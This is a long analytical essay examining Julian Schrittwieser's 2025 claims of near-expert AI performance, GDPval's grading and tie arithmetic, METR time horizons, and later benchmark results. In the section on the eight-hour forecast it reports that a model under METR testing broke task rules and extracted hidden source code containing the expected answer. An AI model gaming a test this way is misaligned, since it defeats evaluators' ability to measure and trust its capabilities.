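# Julian Schrittwieser's reading of OpenAI's GDPval results as evidence of near-expert AI performance

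## What Schrittwieser argued in September 2025

Julian Schrittwieser is an Austrian AI researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 27 September 2025 he published a short essay, "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again", on his personal blog. He argued that AI was improving exponentially, that the improvement extended well beyond programming, and that the best model was "already almost matching" experienced professionals across dozens of occupations. He based the last claim on GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI had introduced that month. It consists of 1,320 knowledge-work tasks from 44 occupations, and human graders compare a model's finished work with a professional's.

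Schrittwieser joined Anthropic in October 2024 after ten years at Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaGo, the first program to defeat humans at Go, and AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi from scratch. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2020) then described a system that mastered the same games without knowing their rules beforehand. Before joining Anthropic, he also proposed a stricter form of the Turing test on his blog. In each exchange, a judge would choose the response they preferred, and the machine would try to be chosen as often as possible. GDPval is close to that test, but it uses professional work instead of conversation.

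### The dispute over a bubble and a plateau

In the autumn of 2025, critics combined two complaints about AI, that investors had created a bubble by putting in more money than the technology could earn back, and that the models had reached a plateau. Schrittwieser wrote on X that, as a researcher at a frontier lab, he was often surprised by how little public discussion reflected current progress. He said he meant his essay to summarise recent studies and set out what to expect over the next one to two years. His evidence is much less relevant to the bubble than to the plateau, since investors can overpay for a technology that keeps improving.

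OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August had prompted the recent talk of a plateau. Close observers had a more mixed view of the release. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps fast enough for models to manage eight-hour software tasks by August. Instead, he saw progress "somewhat faster than the historical rate", with no very large jumps. GPT-5 could therefore disappoint people who expected a leap and still fit the earlier trend.

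Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, raised a deeper objection. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), released the day before the essay appeared, he argued that large language models are a dead end because they cannot learn on the job as people do. Rising test scores don't really answer this objection, because a set of separate tasks, each started from scratch, doesn't measure that kind of learning.

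### From COVID-19 to time horizons

Schrittwieser began by comparing the discussion of AI to the first weeks of COVID-19. Anyone who extrapolated the infection curve could see a global pandemic coming, he wrote, but politicians and journalists kept treating it as "a remote possibility or a localized phenomenon". He thought commentators on AI were repeating this error in two ways. Some saw that a model still made mistakes when writing a program and concluded that AI would never do the job properly, although a few years earlier a model writing programs at all would have been science fiction. Others chatted with two successive models, noticed little difference, and decided that progress had stopped.

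The analogy shows only that a quantity that doubles regularly can look negligible until shortly before it becomes enormous. It doesn't explain why the quantity doubles. Epidemiologists could explain the growth in COVID-19 cases, since each infected person infected several more. For AI, Schrittwieser had to point to the growth curve itself, which he took from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own.

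METR's measure is the time horizon. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the organisation rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need for it. Researchers run a model on software tasks of many lengths and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human working time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, though the model itself may finish them in minutes.

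These horizons fall near a straight line when plotted against release dates on a logarithmic scale. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) calls that scale the remarkable thing about the graph, because a straight line there means a fixed doubling time. A horizon *h*₀ grows after *t* months to *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time. METR put *d* at about seven months, which multiplies the horizon by roughly 3.3 each year. Even if METR had overstated every horizon tenfold, models would reach a given length only about two years later, because a tenfold increase takes a little more than three doublings.

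Schrittwieser then ran a small test of the trend. METR's original study had ended with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had a horizon of about an hour. Sonnet 3.7 was seven months old when he wrote, exactly one doubling time, so the best models should have reached two hours by then. METR's updated chart added Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, and he read them as slightly above the trend, at more than two hours. That slightly overstated Grok 4's horizon. *tdko s shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gave it as 1 hour 50 minutes and GPT-5's as 2 hours 17 minutes. But the prediction held for the best model, and this is the strongest step in the essay because METR had published the trend before anyone could measure the new models.

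It is unclear how much METR's graph shows about ordinary work. METR also scores its tasks for "messiness". PPC Land, a marketing trade publication that covered the essay, noted that they average about 3 on a 16-point scale, where normal software engineering rates 7 or 8. The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an interview with METR's Beth Barnes and David Rein, presents the two people behind the graph as its most careful readers.

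### GDPval as the answer to the software objection

Schrittwieser himself raised the objection that software may be a special case. Engineers at AI companies know programming better than any other job, so they may have built models that are unusually good at it. A trend in programming might then be weak evidence of a similar trend in accounting or nursing.

In reply, Schrittwieser cited GDPval, for which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI had collected tasks from professionals in nine sectors of the American economy, with 14 years of experience on average. Each task requires a deliverable, a finished work product such as a spreadsheet, a report or a slide deck. In a blind pairwise comparison, graders from the same occupation rank the model's deliverable against the professional's, or call a tie, without knowing which is which. Schrittwieser saw the same upward trend in these results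 as in METR's data, with GPT-5 "astonishingly close" to human performance.

He also anticipated the objection that progress seemed to flatten towards GPT-5 on OpenAI's chart of its own successive models. He attributed this mostly to GPT-5 being a consumer product, and pointed to Claude Opus 4.1, which had come out slightly earlier and scored higher. Two days after the essay, Import AI (2025), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported that graders judged Claude's work better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The figure for GPT-5's best version was 38.8%.

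Claude's result shows that the trend in OpenAI's models understated what the best models could do. It is weaker evidence that progress at the frontier wasn't slowing, because one Claude model and a series of OpenAI models don't form a single trend. Testing for a slowdown would require results on the same tasks from earlier Claude models, or from later models by any company.

The METR and GDPval trends also have different shapes, which the essay doesn't mention. Schrittwieser summed up his evidence as "exponential performance improvements over many years and across many industries", but *GDPval* (2025) called the improvement on its benchmark "roughly linear". The benchmark's score is a share of comparisons, which can't exceed 100%, so it could hardly grow exponentially for long. Neither source covered both many years and many industries, since METR measured only software and GDPval's trend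 included only a short run of OpenAI's models. A common cause may drive the two trends, but in September 2025 that was only a reasonable guess.

In a footnote, Schrittwieser remarked that xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the benchmark scores announced at their release would suggest. He mentioned Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. *The flawed Turing test* quotes a similar warning from the social scientist Donald Campbell about "corruption pressures", that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more they distort whatever it was meant to track. A developer that tunes a model to well-known tests will raise its scores on those tests faster than its general ability. GDPval was new in September 2025, so nobody had yet had time to tune models to it. That advantage fades with time, because OpenAI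 published 220 of the tasks and every company that wants to lead the ranking has since had a reason to practise on similar work.

### Whose model, and whose ranking

Schrittwieser works for Anthropic, which made the model he singled out. But the ranking came from OpenAI, a competitor, and he praised OpenAI for publishing a test on which its own model did not come first. This removes the suspicion that Anthropic chose a test to flatter itself.

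It does less for his forecasts, because Anthropic has its own view there. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic's official expectation that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by early 2027, and calls it very unlikely to come true. Employees don't necessarily share that expectation, and Schrittwieser's predictions were much milder. In June 2026, Anthropic itself used lengthening task horizons as evidence in *When AI builds itself*.

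### The three forecasts

From these trends Schrittwieser drew what he considered a conservative extrapolation. 2026 would be a pivotal year for the widespread integration of AI into the economy, and he attached three dated predictions:

- By mid-2026, models will be able to work autonomously for a full day of eight working hours.
- Before the end of 2026, at least one model will match the performance of human experts across many industries.
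- By the end of 2027, models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks.

He added that drawing straight lines on graphs probably predicts the future better than most experts do, including those in the relevant field.

The eight-hour forecast follows fairly directly from METR's data if it refers to a 50% time horizon. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so reaching eight hours would take about 1.8 doublings. At seven months per doubling, a model would get there around the end of August 2026. Greenblatt estimated that horizons had been doubling about every 135 days during 2025, and at that pace a model would get there in April 2026. The forecast date of mid-2026 falls between the two.

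Schrittwieser gave no success rate for his forecast. Few employers would call a worker autonomous if they failed at half of the day's assignments. At 80% success, according to tdko, GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, which would have to double more than four times. The same arithmetic gives a date in early 2028 on the seven-month trend, or March 2027 on the faster one, so the choice of threshold moves the forecast by about a year or more.

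A natural measure of his prediction about matching experts is parity on GDPval, the point at which graders prefer the model's work as often as the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 was already near parity, counting ties as well as wins. The forecast for 2027 is the least precise because "frequently" and "many" have no numbers attached. Read loosely, it was close to true on the day he published it, since graders already preferred the model's deliverable in some comparisons.

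### A level, a trend and a consequence

The essay moves quickly between claims that need different evidence. One is that the best model in September 2025 produced work of nearly expert quality. This claim rests on GDPval alone, so it depends on what the graders were comparing and how well they judged. Another is that improvement will continue at something like its past rate. METR's record matters more for this claim than any single score, and later models can confirm or refute it.

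Schrittwieser also argued that businesses would widely adopt AI in 2026 as a result. Neither benchmark measures adoption. Somebody has to check a model's work before relying on it, and GDPval tasks come with complete instructions and files, whereas employees often have to ask colleagues what the task is. In *Evaluating GDPVal, OpenAI's Eval for Economic Value*, the economists who host Justified Posteriors described the benchmark as a "bottom-up" approach to economic impact that evaluates hundreds of tasks and weights them by their value in the economy. They contrasted it with the economist Daron Acemoglu's "top-down" approach.

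Almost any combination of these claims could be true without the others. A model might equal professionals on self-contained tasks while firms hardly change how they work. Firms might also adopt a model that falls well short of experts, because it costs so little.

### Reception and later remarks

Press and blog coverage was mostly favorable. PPC Land published a long, approving summary but hedged the forecasts, using "may" and "could" where Schrittwieser had written "will". A Turkish commentary, *Çarpan Etkisinin Kör Noktası* ("The Blind Spot of the Multiplier Effect"), endorsed the comparison with the pandemic.

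Readers who argued about the essay online were more critical. Several responded to its COVID-19 example by pointing out that infections stopped growing exponentially too. Critics also noted that airliners got faster for decades and then stopped, and that nobody can tell from the steep part of an S-shaped curve how much of it remains. Some argued that progress would be limited because developers had already used most of the worthwhile text on the internet. Defenders replied that nobody was predicting endless growth. They argued that after years of steady doubling, another doubling was the most likely next step, and that one or two more years would be enough to carry models past human experts. They added that anyone who expects progress to halt now should explain why it would happen now.

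Schrittwieser's defenders have the stronger case for the next year or two, the only period his forecasts cover. One critic complained that nothing could falsify the argument, which seems wrong because Schrittwieser gave dates. A more serious objection is that experts don't make the routine errors that models make, so "near-expert" misdescribes a model even when its average output looks good. Extrapolation can't resolve that objection, and people still disagree about the method itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had expected too little progress. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, contends that extrapolations of METR's graph far exceed what AI achieves on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

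Schrittwieser discussed the subject again in October 2025 on the MAD Podcast, hosted by the investor Matt Turck. The episode took its title from the essay and opened with the line "We're not seeing any slowdown." He said task lengths were doubling every three or four months, about twice the pace he had cited in September. The September figure of seven months was METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019, while the newer figure describes recent progress. METR had already noted that progress since 2024 might be faster, and its revision in early 2026 confirmed the faster recent pace, which *METR Time Horizons* put at tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months or slightly more. In his post about the episode, Schrittwieser listed trends in AI, reinforcement learning, agents and scaling among its topics, and did not mention GDPval.

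## The blind comparison behind the near-expert claim

Schrittwieser based his claim that Claude Opus 4.1 was almost matching industry experts on one number, its GDPval score of 47.6%, which counts ties as well as wins. How close that score comes to expert work depends on what OpenAI asked the models to do and how graders compared the results. It also depends on how often graders called a tie, which his essay did not discuss.

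### How OpenAI chose the occupations and tasks

*GDPval* covers the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, from real estate at 13.8% down to information, mostly media jobs, at 5.4%. It includes the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wage bill in each sector, except retail, which has only four, for a total of 44. A wage bill depends on headcount as well as pay, so the list includes order clerks and customer service representatives as well as lawyers and financial managers.

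To decide which occupations were digital, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the tasks listed in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, into manual work and digital or knowledge work. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance, frequency and relevance, were digital or knowledge work. The sorting was generous, since GPT-4o counted answering the telephone and advising customers on the care of merchandise as digital, which let counter and rental clerks qualify with 64%. Registered nurses qualified with 81%. But every GDPval task asks for a file that a grader can open, so a nursing task might ask for a care plan, and a model can do well on it without doing any of the physical work of nursing.

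Professionals wrote the tasks based on their own past work. OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten, after an interview, a background check and a quiz, and paid at least $40 an hour. Each writer supplied a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable that fulfilled it. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements, then a reviewer from the same occupation checked that it was realistic and that a colleague could complete it with the material supplied. Another expert worked through revisions with the writer until the task passed. Each task went through at least three human reviews, and the average was five.

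Experts rated the gold subset 4.5 out of 5 for how well it represented their work. But it has only five tasks per occupation and covers 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O*NET lists, or 14%. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* pointed out that a camp director and an employee of a city community centre, both recreation workers, would probably disagree about which tasks represent their job. The five-task quota also gives every occupation equal weight in the score, so concierges count as much as registered nurses, whose combined earnings are about 180 times as large.

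### One task, from prompt to grade

OpenAI's conference poster for *GDPval* illustrates the grading with a task in which the model acts as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club offers a secondary membership that lets incoming members stay on the property while they buy or build a house there. The concierge has to write a standard operating procedure for booking those stays. It must be a "professionally branded" PDF with screenshots, fit for both print and screen. The request comes with two Word files, one listing the booking steps and the other containing the screenshots.

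The model therefore only has to put known booking steps in order, match each to the right picture and produce a document that new staff could follow. A grader then opens the request, the two Word files and the competing PDFs, ranks the PDFs and writes down the reasons. The grader can check every step against the source file, but two competent versions will differ mostly in clarity and layout.

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) states that the task writers themselves produced the human deliverables. This probably favours the humans somewhat, because each writer knew what the request was meant to produce and could revise the task during review, while the model had a single attempt.

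### How much the grades can bear

For each of the 220 prompts, OpenAI's researchers took three samples from each model and had three graders judge each sample. That makes nine comparisons per prompt and 1,980 per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model took roughly 2,000 hours of professional time, which few benchmarks match.

The graders often disagreed. The researchers scored a verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model, 0 if the grader preferred the human and 0.5 for a tie. They defined the agreement between two graders as 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|, averaged over all pairs of verdicts on the same sample. By that measure, human graders agreed 71% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins. Random disagreement moves every model's score towards 50%, which raises the scores of weak models and lowers those of strong ones. It has less effect on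 a model like Claude Opus 4.1, whose score was already near 50%.

The sample of tasks also adds uncertainty. The 1,980 comparisons aren't independent, because each prompt is shared by nine of them. The 95% margin around Claude's score would be about 2 percentage points either way if all the comparisons were independent, and nearly 7 if the nine for each prompt always came out the same way. The true margin is between those two figures.

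The comparison was also not perfectly blind. OpenAI's researchers removed model names from the filenames but didn't change the content, and they acknowledged in *GDPval* that graders might have recognised some of the models. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who suspected that a model had done the work might have marked it down or been impressed by it, and nobody has measured which happened more often.

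### The scores, and some errors in reporting them

GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting came behind Claude with 38.8%, and GPT-4o, about fifteen months older, scored about 12%. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gave 34.1% for o3, which OpenAI released between the two. Schrittwieser's essay describes a benchmark of 1,320 tasks, but all of these results come from the 220 tasks in the gold subset.

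Some launch coverage gave Claude 49% and GPT-5 40.6%, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, a reprint of TechCrunch's report, gave GPT-4o 13.7%. All three figures are one to two points above the paper's, which suggests they came from an earlier count of the same grades. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) already had the paper's figure for Claude, 47.6%, on launch day.

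The first versions of the *GDPval* paper reported that Claude had won or tied 47.6% of comparisons, but the next sentence said that models had matched or beaten the experts in "just over half the tasks". OpenAI's researchers corrected this to "just under half" in the final version, for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. A more common mistake, which TechRadar made, was to treat 47.6% as the share of comparisons that Claude won outright. Counting ties changes how far the model was from parity.

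### Where parity lies when ties count

Let *w*, *t* and *l* be the shares of comparisons that the model wins, ties and loses, so that *w* + *t* + *l* = 1. Graders prefer the two sides equally often when *w* = *l*. Then *w* = (1 − *t*)/2, and the wins-plus-ties rate at parity is

*w* + *t* = (1 + *t*)/2.

At parity, a model's wins-plus-ties rate equals 50% only if there are no ties. If graders call a tie in 20% of comparisons, each side wins 40%, and the model's rate is 60%. The 50% "parity line" on the poster for *GDPval* is therefore too low for scores that include ties. The research group Epoch AI notes that GDPval's public leaderboard now reports wins separately from wins plus ties, which lets readers make the correction.

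For the 2025 scores, the useful figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), the announcement of a later model, which split GPT-5's old score into its parts. GPT-5 had won 35.5% of comparisons outright and tied 3.3%. Parity for GPT-5 was thus 51.7%, and it fell 13 points short. That announcement compared only OpenAI's own models, so it gave no such split for Claude. What follows from Claude's 47.6% alone is that graders preferred the human's work in the other 52.4% of comparisons. How often they preferred Claude's depends on the tie rate:

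| If Claude's tie rate was | Claude won | Claude lost | Parity | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3%, as for GPT-5 | 44.3% | 52.4% | 51.7% | 4 points |
| 10% | 37.6% | 52.4% | 55.0% | 7 points |
| 20% | 27.6% | 52.4% | 60.0% | 12 points |

In the last row, Claude is almost as far from parity as GPT-5 actually was, and "almost matching" would be hard to defend. A tie rate that high is possible, since GPT-5.2 Thinking, a stronger model, tied in about 21% of its comparisons. But Claude's tie rate was more likely close to GPT-5's, because OpenAI published their scores together, from the same tasks and grading method. If so, Claude falls about 4 points short of parity, which is within sampling error, and Schrittwieser's phrase fairly describes the average score.

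### Why GPT-5 came second

Schrittwieser explained GPT-5's lower score mostly by its being a consumer product. The results suggest a more specific cause. In the first version of *GDPval*, OpenAI's researchers found that Claude excelled at aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 excelled at accuracy, by which they meant following instructions and calculating correctly. The final version credits GPT-5 with instruction following instead. It also includes a breakdown of the faults that graders mentioned in their written reasons, which the researchers had a model sort into categories. The figures are percentages of all samples:

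| Fault | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.68 | 2.22 |
| Omits requested deliverables | 1.77 | 1.36 |
| Omits required content | 3.79 | 5.40 |
| Omits required visuals | 2.42 | 2.47 |
| Delivers wrong format | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Provides unusable files | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Broken formatting | 2.58 | 5.05 |

GPT-5 is only half a percentage point better than Claude on accuracy here, and it has no overall advantage in following instructions. It left out required content more often than Claude did, and its formatting was broken twice as often. These labels cover only 15% of Claude's samples and 18% of GPT-5's, although graders preferred the human's work in more than half of all comparisons. Most losses must have had causes that the categories don't capture.

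An experiment with GPT-5's prompt gives better evidence that formatting mattered. The researchers gave GPT-5 the same general instructions for every task, telling it to convert its files into images and look at them before submitting, to avoid unusual characters and to keep its text short. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the share of cases in which GPT-5 inspected its own output rose from 15% to 97%. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, more than half of the 8.8 points that separated it from Claude.

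The two models also ran under different conditions. OpenAI's researchers used Claude through its own app to include a recent upgrade that lets it create and edit files. They ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's own set-up, with web search, a tool for running code and some additional software libraries. The scores therefore compare models together with their tools. The researchers also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 through their own apps, but those models left out requested deliverables in 7.8% and 6.0% of samples, so using an app did not guarantee success.

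OpenAI may have neglected office files because it was building for consumers, so Schrittwieser could still be right about the underlying reason. GDPval doesn't test that, and Claude was the one tested in the form its customers use. His wider point holds up better. GPT-5's score understated what models could do at the time, and a better prompt raised it.

### Results by sector, format and length

Scores varied widely around the average. In government, retail and wholesale trade the strongest models approached parity, while in some other sectors every model scored poorly. Transformer reported that graders usually judged both Claude and GPT-5 better than the humans at software development. Schrittwieser cited GDPval to show that progress wasn't limited to programming. The benchmark did show substantial progress elsewhere, but his argument is weakened because programming was still among the models'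 best subjects. The scores for individual occupations aren't very reliable, since each is based on five tasks and one task can move it by 20 points.

File format made an even larger difference. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) read the rates off OpenAI's chart. Claude scored 48% on PowerPoint files, 46% on PDFs, 45% on Excel files and 50% on a mixed group of other formats, but 14% on plain text. GPT-5 scored 36% on Excel files, 49% on the other formats and 22% on plain text, the only category where it beat Claude. The Decoder called these figures win rates. If they exclude ties, they suggest that Claude rarely tied, because their weighted average would probably be only a few points below 47.6%.

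The Decoder's explanation is that graders prefer tidy layout and strong visuals even when the content is no better, and that plain text removes this advantage. The launch-day version of *GDPval* made a similar suggestion, describing plain text as "more of a measure of pure textual intelligence", a phrase that OpenAI's researchers later removed. They had reason to be careful because, as they noted, plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and to be of different kinds. A reply to an angry customer tests tact, which a spreadsheet does not, so the low score may reflect the type of work more than the missing layout. There are also few plain-text tasks, since PDFs, Excel files and the mixed group make up more than 80% of deliverables, and slides and plain text together make up the rest.

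Scores were highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and they fell steadily as tasks got longer. METR found the same pattern in software. The median task in the gold subset takes five hours, and a quarter take ten or more. "Near-expert" is therefore most accurate for the shorter tasks, and an average over all lengths overstates how well models did on tasks that take a professional a full day.

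### Is good presentation part of good work?

Presentation is part of the job in much of GDPval, so it would be a mistake to discount Claude's score heavily there because graders may have rewarded polish. The golf club asked for a branded document that staff could follow, so a concierge who delivered the right steps in an ugly, confusing file would have done the job badly. A client who receives a PDF full of black squares will reasonably wonder what else went wrong. OpenAI's researchers wanted graders to consider structure, style and format, and they counted this as a strength of the benchmark. Graders also noted factual errors about as often in Claude's work as in GPT-5's, so Claude's polish doesn't seem to have hidden a much higher rate of mistakes.

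But that comparison covers only the errors that graders noticed, and errors are easy to miss in some kinds of work. In a walkthrough of *GDPval*, the engineer Aman Arora reproduced one of the public tasks, which is for auditors. A bank has reported figures on its exposure to financial crime, and the auditor must choose which of them to test. The first step is to calculate a sample size for 90% confidence and a 10% tolerable error rate. An auditor who expects to find no errors needs 22 items, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1. Someone who treats the 10% as a margin of error in a survey gets 68. Either answer would look right in a tab labelled "Sample Size Calculation", so a grader has to follow the working to see which method the author used and whether it suits the audit. Transformer raised a related worry, that graders might not all give accuracy, appearance and usability the same weight.

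Presentation should therefore count for more when the deliverable is meant to be read, as the concierge's manual is, than when others will base further calculations on it. It is also the part of the score that developers can raise most easily. GPT-5 gained its 5 points from instructions about fonts, characters and checking pages, which did not add to its knowledge of auditing.

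## Later tests: the forecasts, and tasks closer to real jobs

### An exponential behind a straight line

Schrittwieser likened GDPval's roughly linear trend to METR's exponential one, but a score capped at 100% can't keep doubling. GPT-4o scored about 12%, and GPT-5 scored 38.8% fifteen months later. That means the score doubled about every nine months, and at that pace it would have reached 100% in August 2026.

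The comparison may still be right, because a skill can grow exponentially while the score it produces does not. If *p* is the wins-plus-ties rate, the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) are the number of comparisons a model wins or ties divided by the number it loses, and they have no upper limit. The odds were about 0.14 for GPT-4o, 0.63 for GPT-5, and 5.6 for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. They doubled about every four months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of 129 days for METR's horizons since 2023. The match is probably luck, since a rising number of ties inflates the odds, but it shows how the same progress could appear as a straight line on one chart and an exponential on another.

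The forecast that a model would match experts before the end of 2026 required only linear improvement. GPT-5 was 13 points short of parity, and OpenAI's models had been gaining about 1.8 points a month. At that rate, they would have closed the gap by March 2026.

The main dispute was whether any trend would continue. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but he argues that forecasters keep predicting the flattening too early. UN demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off. Energy forecasters predicted every year that solar power's growth would level off, while installations kept growing. In early 2026 a Wharton team fitted a flattening curve to METR's own data, and the next model released performed above that curve.

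Alexander recommends Lindy's Law for someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend. This rule of thumb says that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Under this rule, a trend that is *T* years old has an *x*/(*T* + *x*) chance of ending within *x* years. If AI's current trend began in 2019, its chance of ending within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or about 22%.

Alexander picked his examples because the forecasters were wrong, so they don't show how often an early call is right. METR doesn't fit an S-curve because, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings when only the early part of the curve is available. For the same reason, the data can't rule out a bend in the curve next year, though Lindy's Law makes one unlikely.

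### Expert parity, a year early

GPT-5.2 passed parity in December 2025, less than three months after the essay. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, give the split between wins and ties for two versions of it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) has only the combined rates for the later models:

| Model | Won | Tied | Won or tied | Parity at that tie rate |
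|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 38.8% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 21% | 71% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 74% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 83.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 84.9% | – |

The headline rate, which counts ties as well as wins, overstates the jump from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. It rose by 32 points, about 18 of them from ties and 14 from outright wins. But GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons and GPT-5.2 lost 29%, and that improvement doesn't depend on how ties are counted.

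GPT-5.5 was past parity at any plausible tie rate, because its losses would outnumber its wins only if ties made up nearly 70% of its comparisons. OpenAI also reported 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

On GDPval, Schrittwieser's forecast came true a year ahead of its deadline. The forecast said "across many industries", and an average can hide poor results in some occupations. But since all 44 occupations count equally, a model that averages 84.9% can have lost half or more of its comparisons in at most 13 of them, even if it never lost in the others.

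The scores since then are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version meant for the most demanding work, got 82.3%, slightly less than the ordinary GPT-5.5. The difference may be noise, or models may be close to the highest score they can get, because on some tasks it may hardly be possible to improve on the professional's answer. A few tasks have also become easier with time. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a model with web access can now write in hindsight.

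OpenAI then stopped giving the wins-plus-ties rate in its main announcements. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead reports GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Brand and Burnham described it, an AI judge compared models' work with each other's rather than with professionals' work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. On the usual chess rating scale, that gap means the judge would prefer Sol's work about 81% of the time, but it doesn't measure how often Sol beats a person. In September, TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) noted that GDPval was missing from the GPT-6 Astra launch materials, an odd omission for a company that defines artificial general intelligence in terms of economically valuable work.

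### The eight-hour day

The forecast for mid-2026 also came true early on METR's 50% measure. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart in February 2026, and after a correction in March the model's time horizon is about 12 hours, according to Metavert.

By the summer METR could hardly measure the best models. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that estimates above that length are unreliable. Cheating also made measurement harder. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model broke the rules more often than any public model METR had run in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures, METR's normal practice, gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and leaving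 them out gives 71. METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement.

The forecast looks much worse at an 80% success rate. In the spring of 2026, the best public models could reach that rate only on tasks that took a person little more than an hour. The 50% figure also obscures uneven performance across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, around GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third.

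Schrittwieser wrote of models working autonomously for a full day, which is a broader claim than that they can complete tasks of that length. METR bases its task lengths on the time a newcomer would need, such as a new hire or freelance contractor who knows little about the project. It notes that an employee who knows the project would often need less time, and that most jobs involve other people and results that a program can't score. So the forecast was met for self-contained software tasks at a 50% success rate, but METR's data don't support the broader claim.

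The third forecast, that models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks, isn't due until the end of 2027. GPT-5.2 Pro had already beaten the professionals outright in 60% of GDPval comparisons, so by that measure Schrittwieser would be wrong only if the results reversed. Any serious doubt about the forecast therefore has to be about whether GDPval is a good measure.

### What complete instructions leave out

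One reason for that doubt is that GDPval's tasks come with complete instructions. *GDPval* acknowledges this limit, and also that its tasks exclude work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people.

To test how much the instructions matter, OpenAI cut the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length, and GPT-5 did worse. A professional given the shorter prompt would presumably have done worse too, or would have asked the client what was wanted. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5 relied on the missing context, but not that it did so more than a person would.

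Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval together with two tests built on other principles, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expected progress on all three to go with real usefulness, "more as assistants for performing isolated tasks than drop-in replacements for entire jobs". Even a perfect score would leave people planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers do with coding agents. This seems right, and it applies to the harder tests as well, since none of the three lets a model ask a question halfway through. The table adds GDPx, which came out later:

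| Test | Tasks | Average human time | Best score, February 2026 | Newest best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% | 84.9% (April) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | 29 hours | 4% | 15.8% (summer) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | 30% | 82.4% (October, revised test) |
| GDPx | 206 in specialist fields | – | – | 19.3% (November) |

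### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale Labs built the Remote Labor Index from projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork for an average of $600 each. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's, a method similar to GDPval's. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval but only 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

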